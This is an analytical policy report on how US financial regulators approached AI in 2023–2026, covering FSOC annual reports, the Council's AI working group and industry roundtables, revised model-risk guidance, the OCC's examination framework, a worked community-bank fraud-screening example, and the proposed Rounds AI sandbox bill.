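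Lise Kruse, who supervises banks in North Dakota and is a nonvoting member of the Council, said at the December meeting that the industry would benefit from baseline expectations for managing risk that apply to any technology. A bank could measure itself against such a baseline, but not against "responsible adoption", which the chapter never defines. At the same meeting, Bessent instead emphasized that stale regulations could discourage firms from experimenting with AI and, according to FSOC's minutes, encouraged the agencies to eliminate them. The chapter doesn't identify any such regulations and notes only that the White House's science office had asked the public to suggest some.

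A working group may still be a sensible first step if officials don't know which rules get in the way or which risks are growing. According to *美金融穩定監督委員會聚焦AI與地緣政治風險 列2026年監管重點* (方, 2026), by July 2026 the group had reported to the Council on four industry roundtables, and the members were reviewing plans for the 2026 annual report.

### The 2023 and 2024 reports

Unlike the 2025 report, FSOC's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) spends most of its AI passage, which is about two pages long, explaining how AI can go wrong. The passage is in a chapter whose title begins with "Vulnerabilities". According to *Remarks by Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Lee, 2024), this was the first FSOC annual report to cite the growing use of AI in finance as a vulnerability.

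The chapter begins with AI's lack of explainability, which can hide biased or inaccurate results. Lynch later raised this issue with Bessent. The Council made banks responsible for dealing with the problem and regulators responsible for helping to ensure that they do.

The passage then discusses errors in data, which can do more damage in an AI model than in one whose variables a person has chosen, because the AI model draws much of its structure from the data. A model can also be "overfit", meaning that it follows its training data so closely that it fails in new conditions. For example, a credit model trained during ten years of low unemployment may learn that people in a certain trade always repay, when they repaid because the trade was busy. It would then keep approving them in a downturn.

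Generative AI can also produce false statements in convincing prose and give different answers to the same question, and its users may be unable to tell which sources it used. An expert may have to check the result, which takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

Despite this detail, the 2023 recommendations were also mild. FSOC called for monitoring, so that oversight would keep up with or stay ahead of new risks, and asked firms and regulators to build up their expertise. It pointed out that existing rules on risk management and fair lending already apply to AI, and backed international work on cybersecurity. In *FSOC Worries A Lot, Watches, Waits*, the advisory firm FedFin complained at the time that the Council had done little about AI beyond highlighting the risk and adding it to what agencies must monitor.

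In its 2024 report, issued that December, the Council kept AI among its concerns. *Potential Risks to Financial Stability*, a summary by the law firm BakerHostetler, counts 14 vulnerabilities in the report and singles out AI and cybersecurity to explain to clients. Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), said in an OCC statement that the report's recommendations covered traditional and emerging risks, including AI. Lynch's complaint to Bessent about explainability and bias is consistent with the Council's concern about AI.

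Lynch was right that the 2025 chapter drops these subjects. It contains nothing on explainability, bias, false output, overfitting or controls on data, and the word "explainable" appears only in the title of an article in the endnotes. The chapter also omits the reminder that existing rules apply to AI. Those rules still apply, because an annual report cannot repeal them.

FSOC also added subjects in 2025. The 2023 passage covers the use of AI inside financial firms, but not the share prices of AI companies, AI agents, or AI's possible effects on jobs and household finances. The 2025 chapter also covers the risk that a bank that never used AI could still lose money by lending to a data center company. In that respect, its view of systemic risk is wider than before, though much less detailed.

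The larger change is in what the Council wants from regulators. In 2023 it asked whether oversight was keeping pace with AI, but by 2025 it was asking which regulations were slowing AI down and wanted the agencies to use AI themselves.

The working group and the prominence of AI's opportunities were new in 2025. FSOC had already written in 2023 that AI could increase efficiency and innovation but also introduced certain risks, and had listed lower costs and greater accuracy among AI's benefits. National Mortgage Professional's *FSOC* (2025) is therefore wrong to say, "For the first time, FSOC identifies AI as both a risk and an opportunity."

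### Growth as a foundation of stability

Bessent explains the reasoning behind this change in his letter. He argues that growth shrinks debts relative to earnings and brings in tax revenue that improves the government's finances. He later told Congress that it also makes defaults rarer. In his view, regulators tend to overlook these benefits because they weigh the cost of each new rule separately and seldom add up the costs of all of them. Rules that are reasonable individually could then together weaken the borrowers on whom banks depend.

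Bessent makes a similar argument about economic security. If a country can no longer maintain its standard of living, its financial system may suffer too, so he wants regulation to encourage "the flow of credit to strategic sectors". The Council's legal duty to recommend ways to make markets more competitive gives his position some support. Paul Atkins, the chairman of the SEC, told the meeting that growth and resilience were "twin pillars" and that the new focus would not displace risk monitoring. The members approved the report unanimously.

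The best evidence for Bessent's view comes from the chapter on government debt. A rule made after the 2008 crisis required the largest banks to hold as much capital against government bonds as against much riskier assets. FSOC argues that as the stock of bonds grew, the rule discouraged banks from trading them, which may have left the market less able to absorb shocks. Regulators eased the rule in November 2025. This is a plausible case of a safety measure that made the system less safe, but the problem was the rule's design, which would have been flawed whether or not the economy was growing.

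Whether growth protects the financial system depends on what happens to debt. A company with income of $50 million and debt of $100 million owes twice its income. If its income grows by 5 percent a year for five years and its debt stays the same, the debt falls to about 1.6 times income. If income grows at the same rate but debt grows by 8 percent a year, because lenders are more willing to lend to a growing company, the debt rises to 2.3 times income.

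Risk can build up unnoticed in good times because few borrowers default, the property and shares that secure their loans rise in value, and lenders see less reason for caution. The usual warning signs look better while debts grow. A credit model overfit to data from those years would also underestimate the risk.

Nato Balavadze, an analyst at the consultancy Rosa & Roubini Associates, objects in *How FSOC Reframed Financial Stability in 2025* (2026) that the Council's approach assumes deregulation and growth will keep reinforcing each other. Balavadze cites the deregulation before 2008 and later market disruptions to argue that this assumption "often breaks down precisely when it matters most". By narrowing what counts as a vulnerability, the Council also relies more on supervisors and markets to respond after trouble has started. Waters and Warren made related arguments about deregulation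 when Bessent testified.

The bank failures of 2023 support the critics because they happened while the economy was growing, even if Bessent is right to blame distracted supervisors. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank each lost a fifth or more of their deposits in a single day that March. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.1 percent over the first three quarters of that year, and unemployment stayed below 4 percent. FSOC concluded at the time that the failures resulted fundamentally from poor risk management and heavy reliance on uninsured deposits.

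The Council's account of April 2025 supports the same conclusion. The market for government debt withstood a sharp shock that month, and FSOC thinks measures adopted after the turmoil of March 2020 may have helped. These were traditional precautions, such as a standing facility through which the Federal Reserve lends cash against bonds.

The critics' case has gaps too. Balavadze refers to past crises in a single sentence and does not try to show how much deregulation contributed to them. The 2025 report still tracks commercial property, corporate debt and many other markets, though it makes no specific recommendations about them. Bessent also had a point when he told the December meeting that earlier reports described almost every sector and large market as a vulnerability. A list of 14 vulnerabilities does little to help an agency decide what to do first. FedFin, which had no stake in his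 growth agenda, had also found that the 2023 report raised many concerns but proposed little action.

Bessent's argument is therefore a good reason to review particular rules, but it gives little reason to watch debt less closely just because the economy is growing. The aims of encouraging growth and monitoring debt are most likely to conflict over AI. If AI counts as a strategic sector, Bessent favors more credit in his letter for the same companies whose high valuations banks should watch, according to the report's risk paragraph. The report doesn't establish which aim should take priority.

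## The Council's AI working group and its meetings with industry

The first of the report's four AI recommendations gave its task to a new working group of staff from the member agencies. At the December 11, 2025 meeting, according to FSOC's minutes, Christina Skinner described three objectives for the group:

1. to help member agencies adopt AI, so that they regulate and supervise more effectively and efficiently;
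2. to identify regulations that impede financial institutions' responsible use of AI;
3. to assess what investment in AI and adoption of AI mean for financial stability.

Skinner said that under the third objective the group would look at market integrity, the labor market, investment that outpaces adoption, and dependencies in credit, energy and supply chains. A single project could involve several of these. For example, a company might borrow to build a data center and then wait two years for a power connection. It would owe interest on a building that earns nothing, and its lenders might take a loss even if no bank had misused an AI model.

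Democrats in Congress wanted a group with a narrower task. In a letter three weeks before the December meeting (Office of Representative Foster, 2025), Bill Foster and 21 other House Democrats asked Bessent to convene financial, technology and economic experts to estimate how sensitive the financial system was to a rapid fall in the value of AI-related assets. They also asked for the Council to brief Congress within 90 days, by February 18. In the January letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren and three other senators asked for the new AI working group itself to investigate AI debt. Both requests fall under the third objective, but the group's most visible work has served the second.

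### The AI Innovation Series

Bessent said at the December meeting that the Council would hold an "AI Innovation Series" to learn how financial firms use AI, how they manage its risks, and which regulations they find obstructive or unclear. The Council's staff office and the Treasury's AI Transformation Office ran the series together and held four roundtables.

| Date (2026) | Subject | Keynote speaker |
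|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Strategy and governance | Paul Atkins, SEC chairman |
| April 7 | Value generation and efficiency | None reported |
| April 27 | Cybersecurity and risk management | Michelle Bowman, Federal Reserve vice chair for supervision |
| May 19 | Financial stability and economic security | Jonathan Gould, Comptroller of the Currency |

The Treasury's four summaries each list the same mix of participants: senior leaders from banks, asset managers, insurers, technology firms, regulators and financial market utilities, which run payment and clearing systems. The Treasury did not name the firms or say how many people attended. U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, the official page for the meetings, also said "specialized experts" would take part, which could include academics, but the summaries list no such group. They also don't list consumer groups or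 labor unions.

According to U.S. Treasury's *Roundtable on Strategy and Governance* (2026), participants at the first meeting argued that a firm's failure to adopt AI can itself threaten financial stability, because criminals are already using the technology for cyberattacks and fraud. Later that month, in U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Innovation Series* (2026), Bessent said more broadly that regulators were coming to recognize "failure to adopt productivity-enhancing technology as its own risk".

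The participants' narrower claim is fairly strong. A bank that screens payments by hand will struggle against automated fraud, and an attack that stops its payments also hurts the banks waiting for the money. Even Better Markets, a nonprofit that says it works for a financial system that serves more than Wall Street, accepts this much. Its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, says it is an important point that not adopting AI can create risk, and gives the monitoring of fraud and financial crime as an example. Bessent's broader version covers any technology that raises productivity. A bank that is slow to write credit memos will earn less and may lose customers to faster rivals, but that is ordinary competition and seldom endangers anyone else.

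Some of the firms said in April that vendors may add AI to their products without telling the banks that use them, according to U.S. Treasury's *Roundtable on Cybersecurity and Risk Management* (2026). They also worried about "fourth- and fifth-party" risks, which come from a vendor's suppliers and from those suppliers' own suppliers. For example, a bank might buy payroll software from a company that adds another company's chatbot, and the chatbot might run in a third company's data center. The bank has a contract only with the payroll software company, so it can't easily find out whether a hundred other banks rely on the same data center. Regulators could find out by asking all the banks.

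In U.S. Treasury's *Roundtable on Value Generation and Efficiency* (2026), participants reported that the usual ways of validating a model work poorly for generative AI, and that it is hard to keep a person in charge of an AI agent's decisions. Firms were responding with risk limits, tests of hypothetical scenarios and real-time monitoring, some of it by other AI agents. Monitoring by AI may be unavoidable when an agent acts faster than anyone can read, but it is a weak check if the monitoring agent runs on the same underlying model, since both could miss the same mistake.

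Many of the firms' requests concerned the rules on models and vendors, which they wanted regulators to keep flexible and technology-neutral. They also wanted agencies to agree on which AI and cyber incidents a firm must report, and to let firms report them in confidence without punishment. Such protection could give regulators early warning of faults that firms would otherwise hide, though it might let a careless firm escape a penalty. Participants also asked for a common vocabulary for AI agents, standards for how different firms' agents interact, and a discussion of who is liable when an agent shops on a customer's behalf.

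At the last roundtable, participants said that regulators should not hold AI to stricter expectations than people. Supervisors have reason to demand more of a model, even if equal treatment sounds fair for a single decision. A loan officer with poor judgement affects only her own files, whereas a faulty model can repeat one error across every application a bank receives. Some participants also wanted supervisors to give firms credit for using AI effectively, on the grounds that it reduces risk.

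At that meeting, which was about financial stability, participants discussed energy and hardware "chokepoints" and said AI had not yet materially affected the unemployment rate, according to U.S. Treasury's *Roundtable on Financial Stability and Economic Security* (2026). They thought new kinds of work might offset any job losses, and cited Jevons' paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently sometimes increases its total use. If AI halves the hours a financial plan takes and three times as many customers buy one, planners work 50 percent more hours in total, but if only one and a half times as many buy one, they work 25 percent fewer. The Treasury reported no estimate of which is more likely, and its account of the day does not mention AI companies' debts, their share prices, or the danger that many firms will trade on similar models.

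When the series ended, Skinner said in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026) that rules from a different era can make firms reluctant to innovate, and that this reluctance can become a source of risk. The Treasury summarized the results in general terms, reporting that participants saw AI as helpful to growth, productivity and defense against crime, and wanted clearer and more consistent regulation. It said the discussions would inform policy recommendations by the Council and its AI office.

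### The Investment Company Institute's letter

The Investment Company Institute's *Considerations for FSOC on Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* is a three-page letter dated June 11, 2026, to Skinner and Paras Malik, the Treasury's chief AI officer. The Institute, which represents mutual funds, exchange-traded funds and the companies that manage them, wrote that both "under-adoption" and "insufficient oversight" would make the United States less competitive.

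The Institute first asked the Council and its member agencies to review existing law, one use of AI at a time. The agencies would begin by considering how to enforce current rules better, now that AI changes how people cause harm and how others detect it. The Council would then look for gaps that need new rules or legislation. This order makes sense because existing laws against fraud still apply when someone commits it with a cloned voice. It also suits the industry, since no new rule could come until the review was finished, and the Institute proposed no deadline for it.

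The Institute wanted any new policy to be proportionate to risk, specific to finance and neutral between technologies. It stressed that funds need adequate documentation from their AI vendors. It also proposed a permanent forum on AI and cyber resilience, where firms and officials would share information about threats, practice responding to crises and write non-binding best practices.

The Institute also asked for a separate workstream on quantum-resistant cryptography, meaning codes that even a powerful quantum computer should not be able to break. Regulators would map which parts of the financial system depend on today's codes, check whether vendors are ready to switch, and test what would happen if the switch failed. The Council's crisis preparedness group already covered quantum computing, but as one of several subjects.

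Last, the Institute asked for a plan to stop agencies from imposing duplicate or conflicting requirements, with consistent definitions of AI and aligned reporting. This would save firms money and help the Council, which can't combine reports from several agencies if each defines "AI" differently.

The Institute wrote that dependence on a few providers could let a weakness spread across connected institutions, a link that the AI chapter of the Council's annual report did not make. But it did not discuss what would happen to funds if AI shares fell sharply, or if many managers followed similar models and sold at once. Its members would know these risks well, because they manage trillions of dollars of other people's savings.

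### Requests from outside the industry

Groups with other priorities seem to have taken their views on AI mainly to Congress. On May 12, a week before the last roundtable, a coalition of 90 civil rights, consumer and other organizations opposed legislation for AI sandboxes, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Joined by 89 Groups to Oppose Financial AI Sandbox Giveaway* (2026). A similar coalition wrote to Senate leaders in July. Better Markets sent its *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026) to Maxine Waters, who had asked for views on AI in finance.

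In September, state attorneys general also warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, and the attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction. A Senate bill of August 6, *S. 5358 (119th)* (2026), would go further than a working group by giving the Council statutory duties on AI, which a new Treasury Secretary could not drop. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee.

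Some of the same critics did write to the Council about its draft guidance on designating companies, for which it had opened a public docket. In Public Citizen's *Do Not Erode Nonbank Financial Company Designation Authority*, the group joined Americans for Financial Reform's education fund and the Sierra Club in objecting that the draft would make it harder to designate firms that threaten stability. The Treasury's summaries of the AI roundtables contain no invitation to comment, but the Investment Company Institute wrote in anyway, and these critics could have done the same.

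This matters more for some of the group's objectives than for others. Banks and insurers are well placed to identify the rules that get in their way, but less so to assess risks to the whole system. Each firm sees its own models and vendors but not its competitors', and the people who would bear some of the losses were not at the meetings. For example, participants discussed the future of jobs, apparently with no one from a union present.

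### What the Council heard in 2026

The Council held its most detailed published discussion of AI and financial stability on March 25, as part of the quarterly monitor. The minutes do not credit the discussion to the AI working group. According to FSOC, Skinner reported that AI investment had added 0.3 percentage points to US economic growth in 2025. She said hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, had mostly funded construction from their own cash flow but might be starting to borrow more. The Systemic Risk Committee, another of the Council's staff groups, recommended that the Council monitor this debt, including obligations that might not be fully visible on balance sheets.

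A second Treasury official, Luke Pettit, discussed the possibility that AI succeeds and displaces existing software companies. Software is the largest holding in private credit, at about 22 percent of total assets. Pettit said any losses would fall mainly on investors in private credit funds, not on banks. The Democrats' letters had focused on the opposite danger, that AI would earn too little. A lender with loans to both software firms and data centers could lose money in either case.

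FSOC members discussed potential risks from AI and "efforts underway to address those risks" on May 6, although AI was not on the agenda. The minutes cover the discussion in one sentence and do not list the risks or the efforts. It followed a presentation on how agencies would respond if an incident hit several payment and clearing companies at once, so the members may well have had cyberattacks in mind.

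On July 15, Treasury staff presented the AI working group's progress and briefed the members on the roundtables. The quarterly monitor that day also covered cybersecurity, supply chains, and AI's implications for jobs and capital markets. The U.S. Treasury's readout lists these subjects but includes no findings on them. In December, Skinner had listed supply chains and jobs among the concerns for the AI group. On September 29, the members approved the minutes of the July meeting, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*.

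### Progress on the three objectives

The group has shown the least public progress on its first objective, agencies' own use of AI. Firms at the roundtables urged examiners to use AI, and Atkins spoke of building innovation into the SEC's culture, but the Treasury's accounts include no example of an agency adopting a tool through the group.

The second objective, finding impediments, has produced the four published summaries. They are useful lists of complaints, but they seldom identify a particular rule or compare its costs with what it prevents. Banking agencies made one important change during the series, revising their guidance on model risk. Firms had asked on March 4 for a modern approach to validating generative AI, and by April 27 Bowman could cite the revision. The agencies acted under their own powers, and the timing alone does not show that the roundtables influenced them. The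 revision also left the firms' question unsettled, since Gould told the May roundtable that it was not meant for generative AI or AI agents. The Treasury's promised recommendations could still appear in the Council's 2026 annual report, which staff were planning in July.

On the third objective, the effects on stability, the quarterly monitor's March figures are public, but the working group has not published a study. Individual officials have published more. In November, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr gave a speech on the subject, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), which was his fourth in a year entirely about AI.

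The Council's other new groups made more progress in gathering data. In March the household group reported that borrowing by people with weaker credit scores had grown about 7 percent in a year, against 3 percent for all households. In May the market resilience group presented new figures on repo, a form of short-term borrowing against bonds. Cross-border repo was about $4.1 trillion, three times larger than earlier measurements had suggested. The Office of Financial Research had data on those loans because new reporting requirements had taken effect the year before. The senators had asked the AI group to obtain data on AI debt in a similar way, by requiring lenders to report it.

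## Rules on banks' AI models and the proposal for an AI sandbox

### How far banks have adopted AI

Banks have so far used AI mainly to help their own staff, and more cautiously for decisions about loans and payments. In a May speech, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (Cook, 2026), Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook said that financial firms first used AI for laborious work in compliance, call centers and back offices. They also use it to update old code and connect their systems. Cook expected firms to use the next generation of models for work with clients and in markets as well.

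Michael Barr, another governor, had given a similar account in November 2025. In *AI and Central Banking* (Barr, 2025), he said that financial firms used AI most for analyzing text, finding information inside the firm and dealing with customers. He said they were also investing heavily in experiments with AI for credit decisions, fraud detection and trading. Lenders have used older kinds of AI for much longer. Barr cited a 1997 Federal Reserve speech that mentioned AI in consumer loan underwriting.

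Barr's figures for the whole economy suggest a wide gap in AI use between large and small firms, though neither governor gave the share of banks that use AI. Three in four large companies used generative AI in 2024, while the reported rates for smaller companies were in the high single digits. About one in ten job postings in finance mentioned AI skills, twice the share across the economy. Postings show which skills firms want, so they are only a rough guide to how banks use AI.

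Barr warned of the practical limits on "rushing into AI for core business activities". He said decisions that a bank bases on generative AI must be "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". AI developers still struggled to some extent with all of these. He also wanted to reduce the risk that AI would reinforce bias in consumer lending.

In the same speech, Barr urged central banks to adopt AI faster in their own operations, and he was especially pleased with a Federal Reserve project that uses it to translate old code. This is compatible with his call for delay elsewhere, because a programmer can test translated code before anyone relies on it, while a bank may not discover for years that its model has been approving bad loans.

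### The guidance on model risk

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued the main federal guidance on how banks should manage their models, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. In an October 2025 letter to the White House's science office, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, called the guidance "an effective foundation" but said that clarifying it would make AI easier to adopt (Consumer Bankers Association, 2025). On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

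The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. A bank first considers how likely a model is to be wrong, given its complexity, assumptions and data, and then how much depends on it. A model that estimates losses on a $5 billion loan portfolio deserves far more scrutiny than one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch.

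The bank then validates the model, normally before using it. Validation has three parts:

1. conceptual soundness, which means checking that the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense;
2. outcomes analysis, which means comparing the model's estimates with what actually happened;
3. ongoing monitoring, which means checking that the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

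The people who challenge a model need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. A bank that urgently needs a model can start using it before validation is complete, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

The agencies cannot enforce the guidance directly. Examiners will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can act only if poor management of model risk leads the bank to break a law or engage in an "unsafe or unsound" practice.

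The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business unusual for a community bank. The OCC had already confirmed in 2025 that small banks do not have to validate their models every year, according to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*.

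The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, as Gould told the May roundtable. The agencies explain in a footnote that they excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance does cover older forms of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores credit applications. For anything the guidance doesn't cover, a bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to choose controls.

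There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Outcomes analysis works well when a model predicts something that later happens or doesn't, such as a default. A language model that summarizes a customer's complaint makes no such prediction, and many different summaries may be acceptable. Applying rules written for predictive models to language models could make banks do a lot of paperwork without learning whether the language models work.

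But banks may also want advice on a technology because it is new. An opinion article in American Banker objected that the agencies had left bankers on their own to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve acknowledged the gap at one of the Council's roundtables. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, she called for an assessment of whether the Federal Reserve's guidance on AI was "fit for the future" and expected other risk management practices to support the use of generative AI and agents in the meantime. The agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information on banks' use of these systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance.

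The guidance has a second gap that matters more for financial stability. The agencies advise a bank to consider how its models might fail together because they share data, assumptions or methods, but they don't extend this advice to models at different banks. The $30 billion threshold also doesn't account for small banks that all buy the same model.

### What examiners ask about AI

The guidance leaves out generative AI, but Quartz (2026) reported that by June 2026 examiners were asking about AI in routine bank examinations. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced models. According to the article's unnamed sources, the regulators asked whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used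 AI agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

State regulators supervise about 79 percent of US banks. In September their umbrella group published questions examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request, and tiers for ranking the risks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

The OCC followed on November 4 with a framework for its own examiners (OCC (2026)). In line with a recent executive order, the framework uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that federal law had called artificial intelligence. The OCC wrote the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved the text.

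The framework has sixteen components, from privacy to internal audit. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, and that the sophistication of the technology matters less. The OCC gives the example of a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate transactions. Such an agent could be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

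The OCC also distinguishes two kinds of human control, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. A human "in the loop" approves each output before the bank uses it, while a human "on the loop" watches the system and can in practice step in. A bank might choose between them based on how much harm a mistake could do, whether the bank could reverse it, and how many decisions the system makes.

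The framework is much more useful than the April footnote, but the OCC wrote it for examiners. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it sets no expectations for banks, and they are not supposed to use it to assess their own AI. Banks should still find it worth reading because it contains the questions an examiner may ask.

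What an examiner can do about a bad answer is less clear. Elizabeth Warren argued in October that recent policies had made it harder for examiners to criticize a bank and escalate that criticism, and that this could obstruct oversight of the growing risks from AI. She wanted the regulators to scrap those policies, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her argument has some force for AI, because an examiner who finds that a bank barely tested its language model cannot cite a breach of the model risk guidance and may have to wait until the problem is serious enough to count as unsafe.

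### An example: screening fraud alerts at a community bank

A community bank with $800 million in assets might have software that flags about 500 suspicious transactions a month and two analysts who review them. Most turn out to be innocent. A vendor might offer the bank a language model that would read each alert along with the account's history and recommend whether to close the alert or investigate.

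The April guidance does not apply to the new tool because the tool uses generative AI, and the bank is also far below $30 billion. The bank still has to obey the law, including its duty to report suspicious transactions. If it has a national charter, OCC examiners may use the November framework. If it has a state charter, examiners may ask the state regulators' questions.

The bank must first decide what the tool may do. Having an analyst read the whole file before approving each recommendation is fairly safe but saves little time. Letting the tool close alerts itself while an analyst watches saves much more time, but a mistake can go through before anyone sees it. Letting the tool freeze a customer's account would be riskier still, because a wrong decision could leave someone unable to pay rent.

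The bank can validate the tool by testing it on last year's 6,000 alerts, of which 40 turned out to be fraud. If the tool recommends closing 4,500 alerts, including 2 of the 40, it has missed 5 percent of the frauds, which may be acceptable. But 40 cases are too few to estimate the true miss rate precisely. At 95 percent confidence, it could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 17 percent.

The tool is also hard to monitor once it is in use. If it wrongly closes two alerts about real frauds each year, and the analysts recheck one in ten of the alerts it closes, they will catch one of these mistakes about every five years. Customers who lose money will often complain, but the bank gets that evidence only after the loss. The vendor may also replace the underlying model during the year, and the bank's test results would then be for a product it no longer uses.

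A language model can give reasons for every recommendation, and they may be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. An analyst can still check the facts. If the model recommends closing an alert because the customer has paid the same contractor every March, the analyst can check that against the account history. But this takes time, and an analyst who has seen a hundred sound explanations may stop checking.

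If the bank uses the tool's output to refuse credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to specific reasons. Telling the applicant that the system suspected fraud would be risky if nobody at the bank could say why. The Act also forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, so the bank would also want to know whether the tool flags some groups more often without good cause. It may not have the data to find out.

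Neither the April guidance nor the November framework changes these duties. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework acknowledges that AI's complexity and opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation. In April, however, the OCC withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, along with its appendix on safety and compliance issues.

Under the April guidance, a bank should try to understand the design, data and performance of a model it buys, even though the vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret. A bank of this size can ask for test results and for notice before the vendor changes the model, but it has little power to insist because the vendor can refuse and sell to someone else.

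The bank may also need a second company's cooperation. Many community banks keep their accounts and transactions on systems run by a "core provider", so the new tool would have to connect to those systems. In September 2026, federal regulators said core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' checks on vendors, according to *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026).

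On the same day, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the credit union regulator proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on third-party providers. The 2023 guidance covers each stage of a bank's relationship with a vendor, from planning and due diligence to ending the contract. The agencies now consider it "overly detailed" and want banks to concentrate on their riskier vendors, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would remain liable for what vendors do on their behalf in regulated activities.

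The new version would also be non-binding. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies have extended the deadline for comments from November 16 to December 16, and that the Federal Reserve has done the same for a separate guide for the community banks it supervises. Fewer prescribed steps would save our hypothetical bank some paperwork but would not help it get the vendor's test results.

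### The Rounds bill

In February, Bessent told Senator Mike Rounds that the government was considering Rounds's proposal for a sandbox. The proposal is in a bill Rounds introduced on July 29, 2025, with the Republican Thom Tillis and the Democrats Martin Heinrich and Andy Kim. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. French Hill introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 4801, with Ritchie Torres, Bryan Steil and Josh Gottheimer, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Promote AI in Financial Services* (2025). In September 2026, the legislative tracker PolicySoup's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* still listed the Senate bill as in committee.

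The U.S. Senate's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025) would require seven agencies to each set up an "AI Innovation Lab": the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the SEC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the regulators of credit unions and housing finance. Any firm that one of them regulates could apply to test a financial product that makes substantial use of AI. Insurance is excluded. A technology vendor that none of the agencies regulates could not apply itself, but a bank could apply to test the vendor's product. Several firms could also apply together.

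The applicant would name the regulation it wants the agency to waive or modify, propose another way to comply, and explain why its method is essential and how it would manage the risks. It would also have to submit:

- an explanation of how the project would serve the public interest, widen access to financial products or protect consumers or investors;
- an explanation of how it would bring a further benefit, such as efficiency, innovation or better risk management;
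- reasons to believe that it would not threaten the financial system or national security, or conflict with the aims of the laws against money laundering;
- a proposed end date and limits on the project's size, scope and growth;
- a detailed business plan and an estimate of the economic impact.

The agency would have to approve any application that more likely than not met these standards. During the test, it could enforce the chosen regulation only as the firm's plan sets out, and other agencies generally could not enforce it. If the firm wanted relief from another agency's regulation, both agencies would have to agree. Every agency would keep its power to act against fraud and unsafe or unsound practices, and could ask a court to stop a test that put consumers in immediate danger or threatened financial markets.

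An agency would have 120 days to decide and could extend that by another 120. If it had not decided by then, the application would be approved automatically. The bill does not state what happens if the agency misses the first deadline without extending it.

Rounds described his idea to Bessent as a "time-limited" sandbox, but the bill sets no maximum length for tests. Each approval would have an end date at least one year away, and the agencies would have to write procedures for extending approvals. An agency could therefore keep tests short or let them run for years.

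### The case for and against a sandbox

In a statement quoted by Mintz (2025), Rounds argues that "a safe space for experimentation" would help firms innovate and regulators learn, without "outdated rules that don't fit today's technology". The argument about learning is stronger than the one about innovation. Regulators left generative AI out of the April guidance partly because it was changing so fast, and they will find it easier to write good rules if they have watched banks use it. A small test also limits the harm if a tool wrongly blocks, say, 3 percent of payments, because the bank can discover the fault with 2,000 customers instead of two million.

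The claim about outdated rules needs more evidence. A sandbox can help only with binding rules, and much of what governs a bank's AI is guidance that no agency can enforce. The community bank in the example is not subject to any model risk regulation that could be waived. It lacks data, expertise and bargaining power, and the bill would not require a vendor or core provider to give it anything.

Joint applications could provide more data. If twenty similar banks tested the same tool and pooled their results, they would have about 800 frauds to test it on. If the tool missed 5 percent of them, its true miss rate would be roughly 4 to 7 percent, which is precise enough to act on. But banks may be able to do this without a waiver, as long as they respect their customers' privacy.

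The bill's text gives some support to the civil rights and consumer groups that oppose AI sandboxes. The bill does not require a firm to tell customers that they are part of a test or to compensate them if it goes wrong. An agency could make both a condition of approval, but it could hardly do so for a project that was approved automatically because the agency's staff ran out of time. This is most likely to happen when many firms apply at once.

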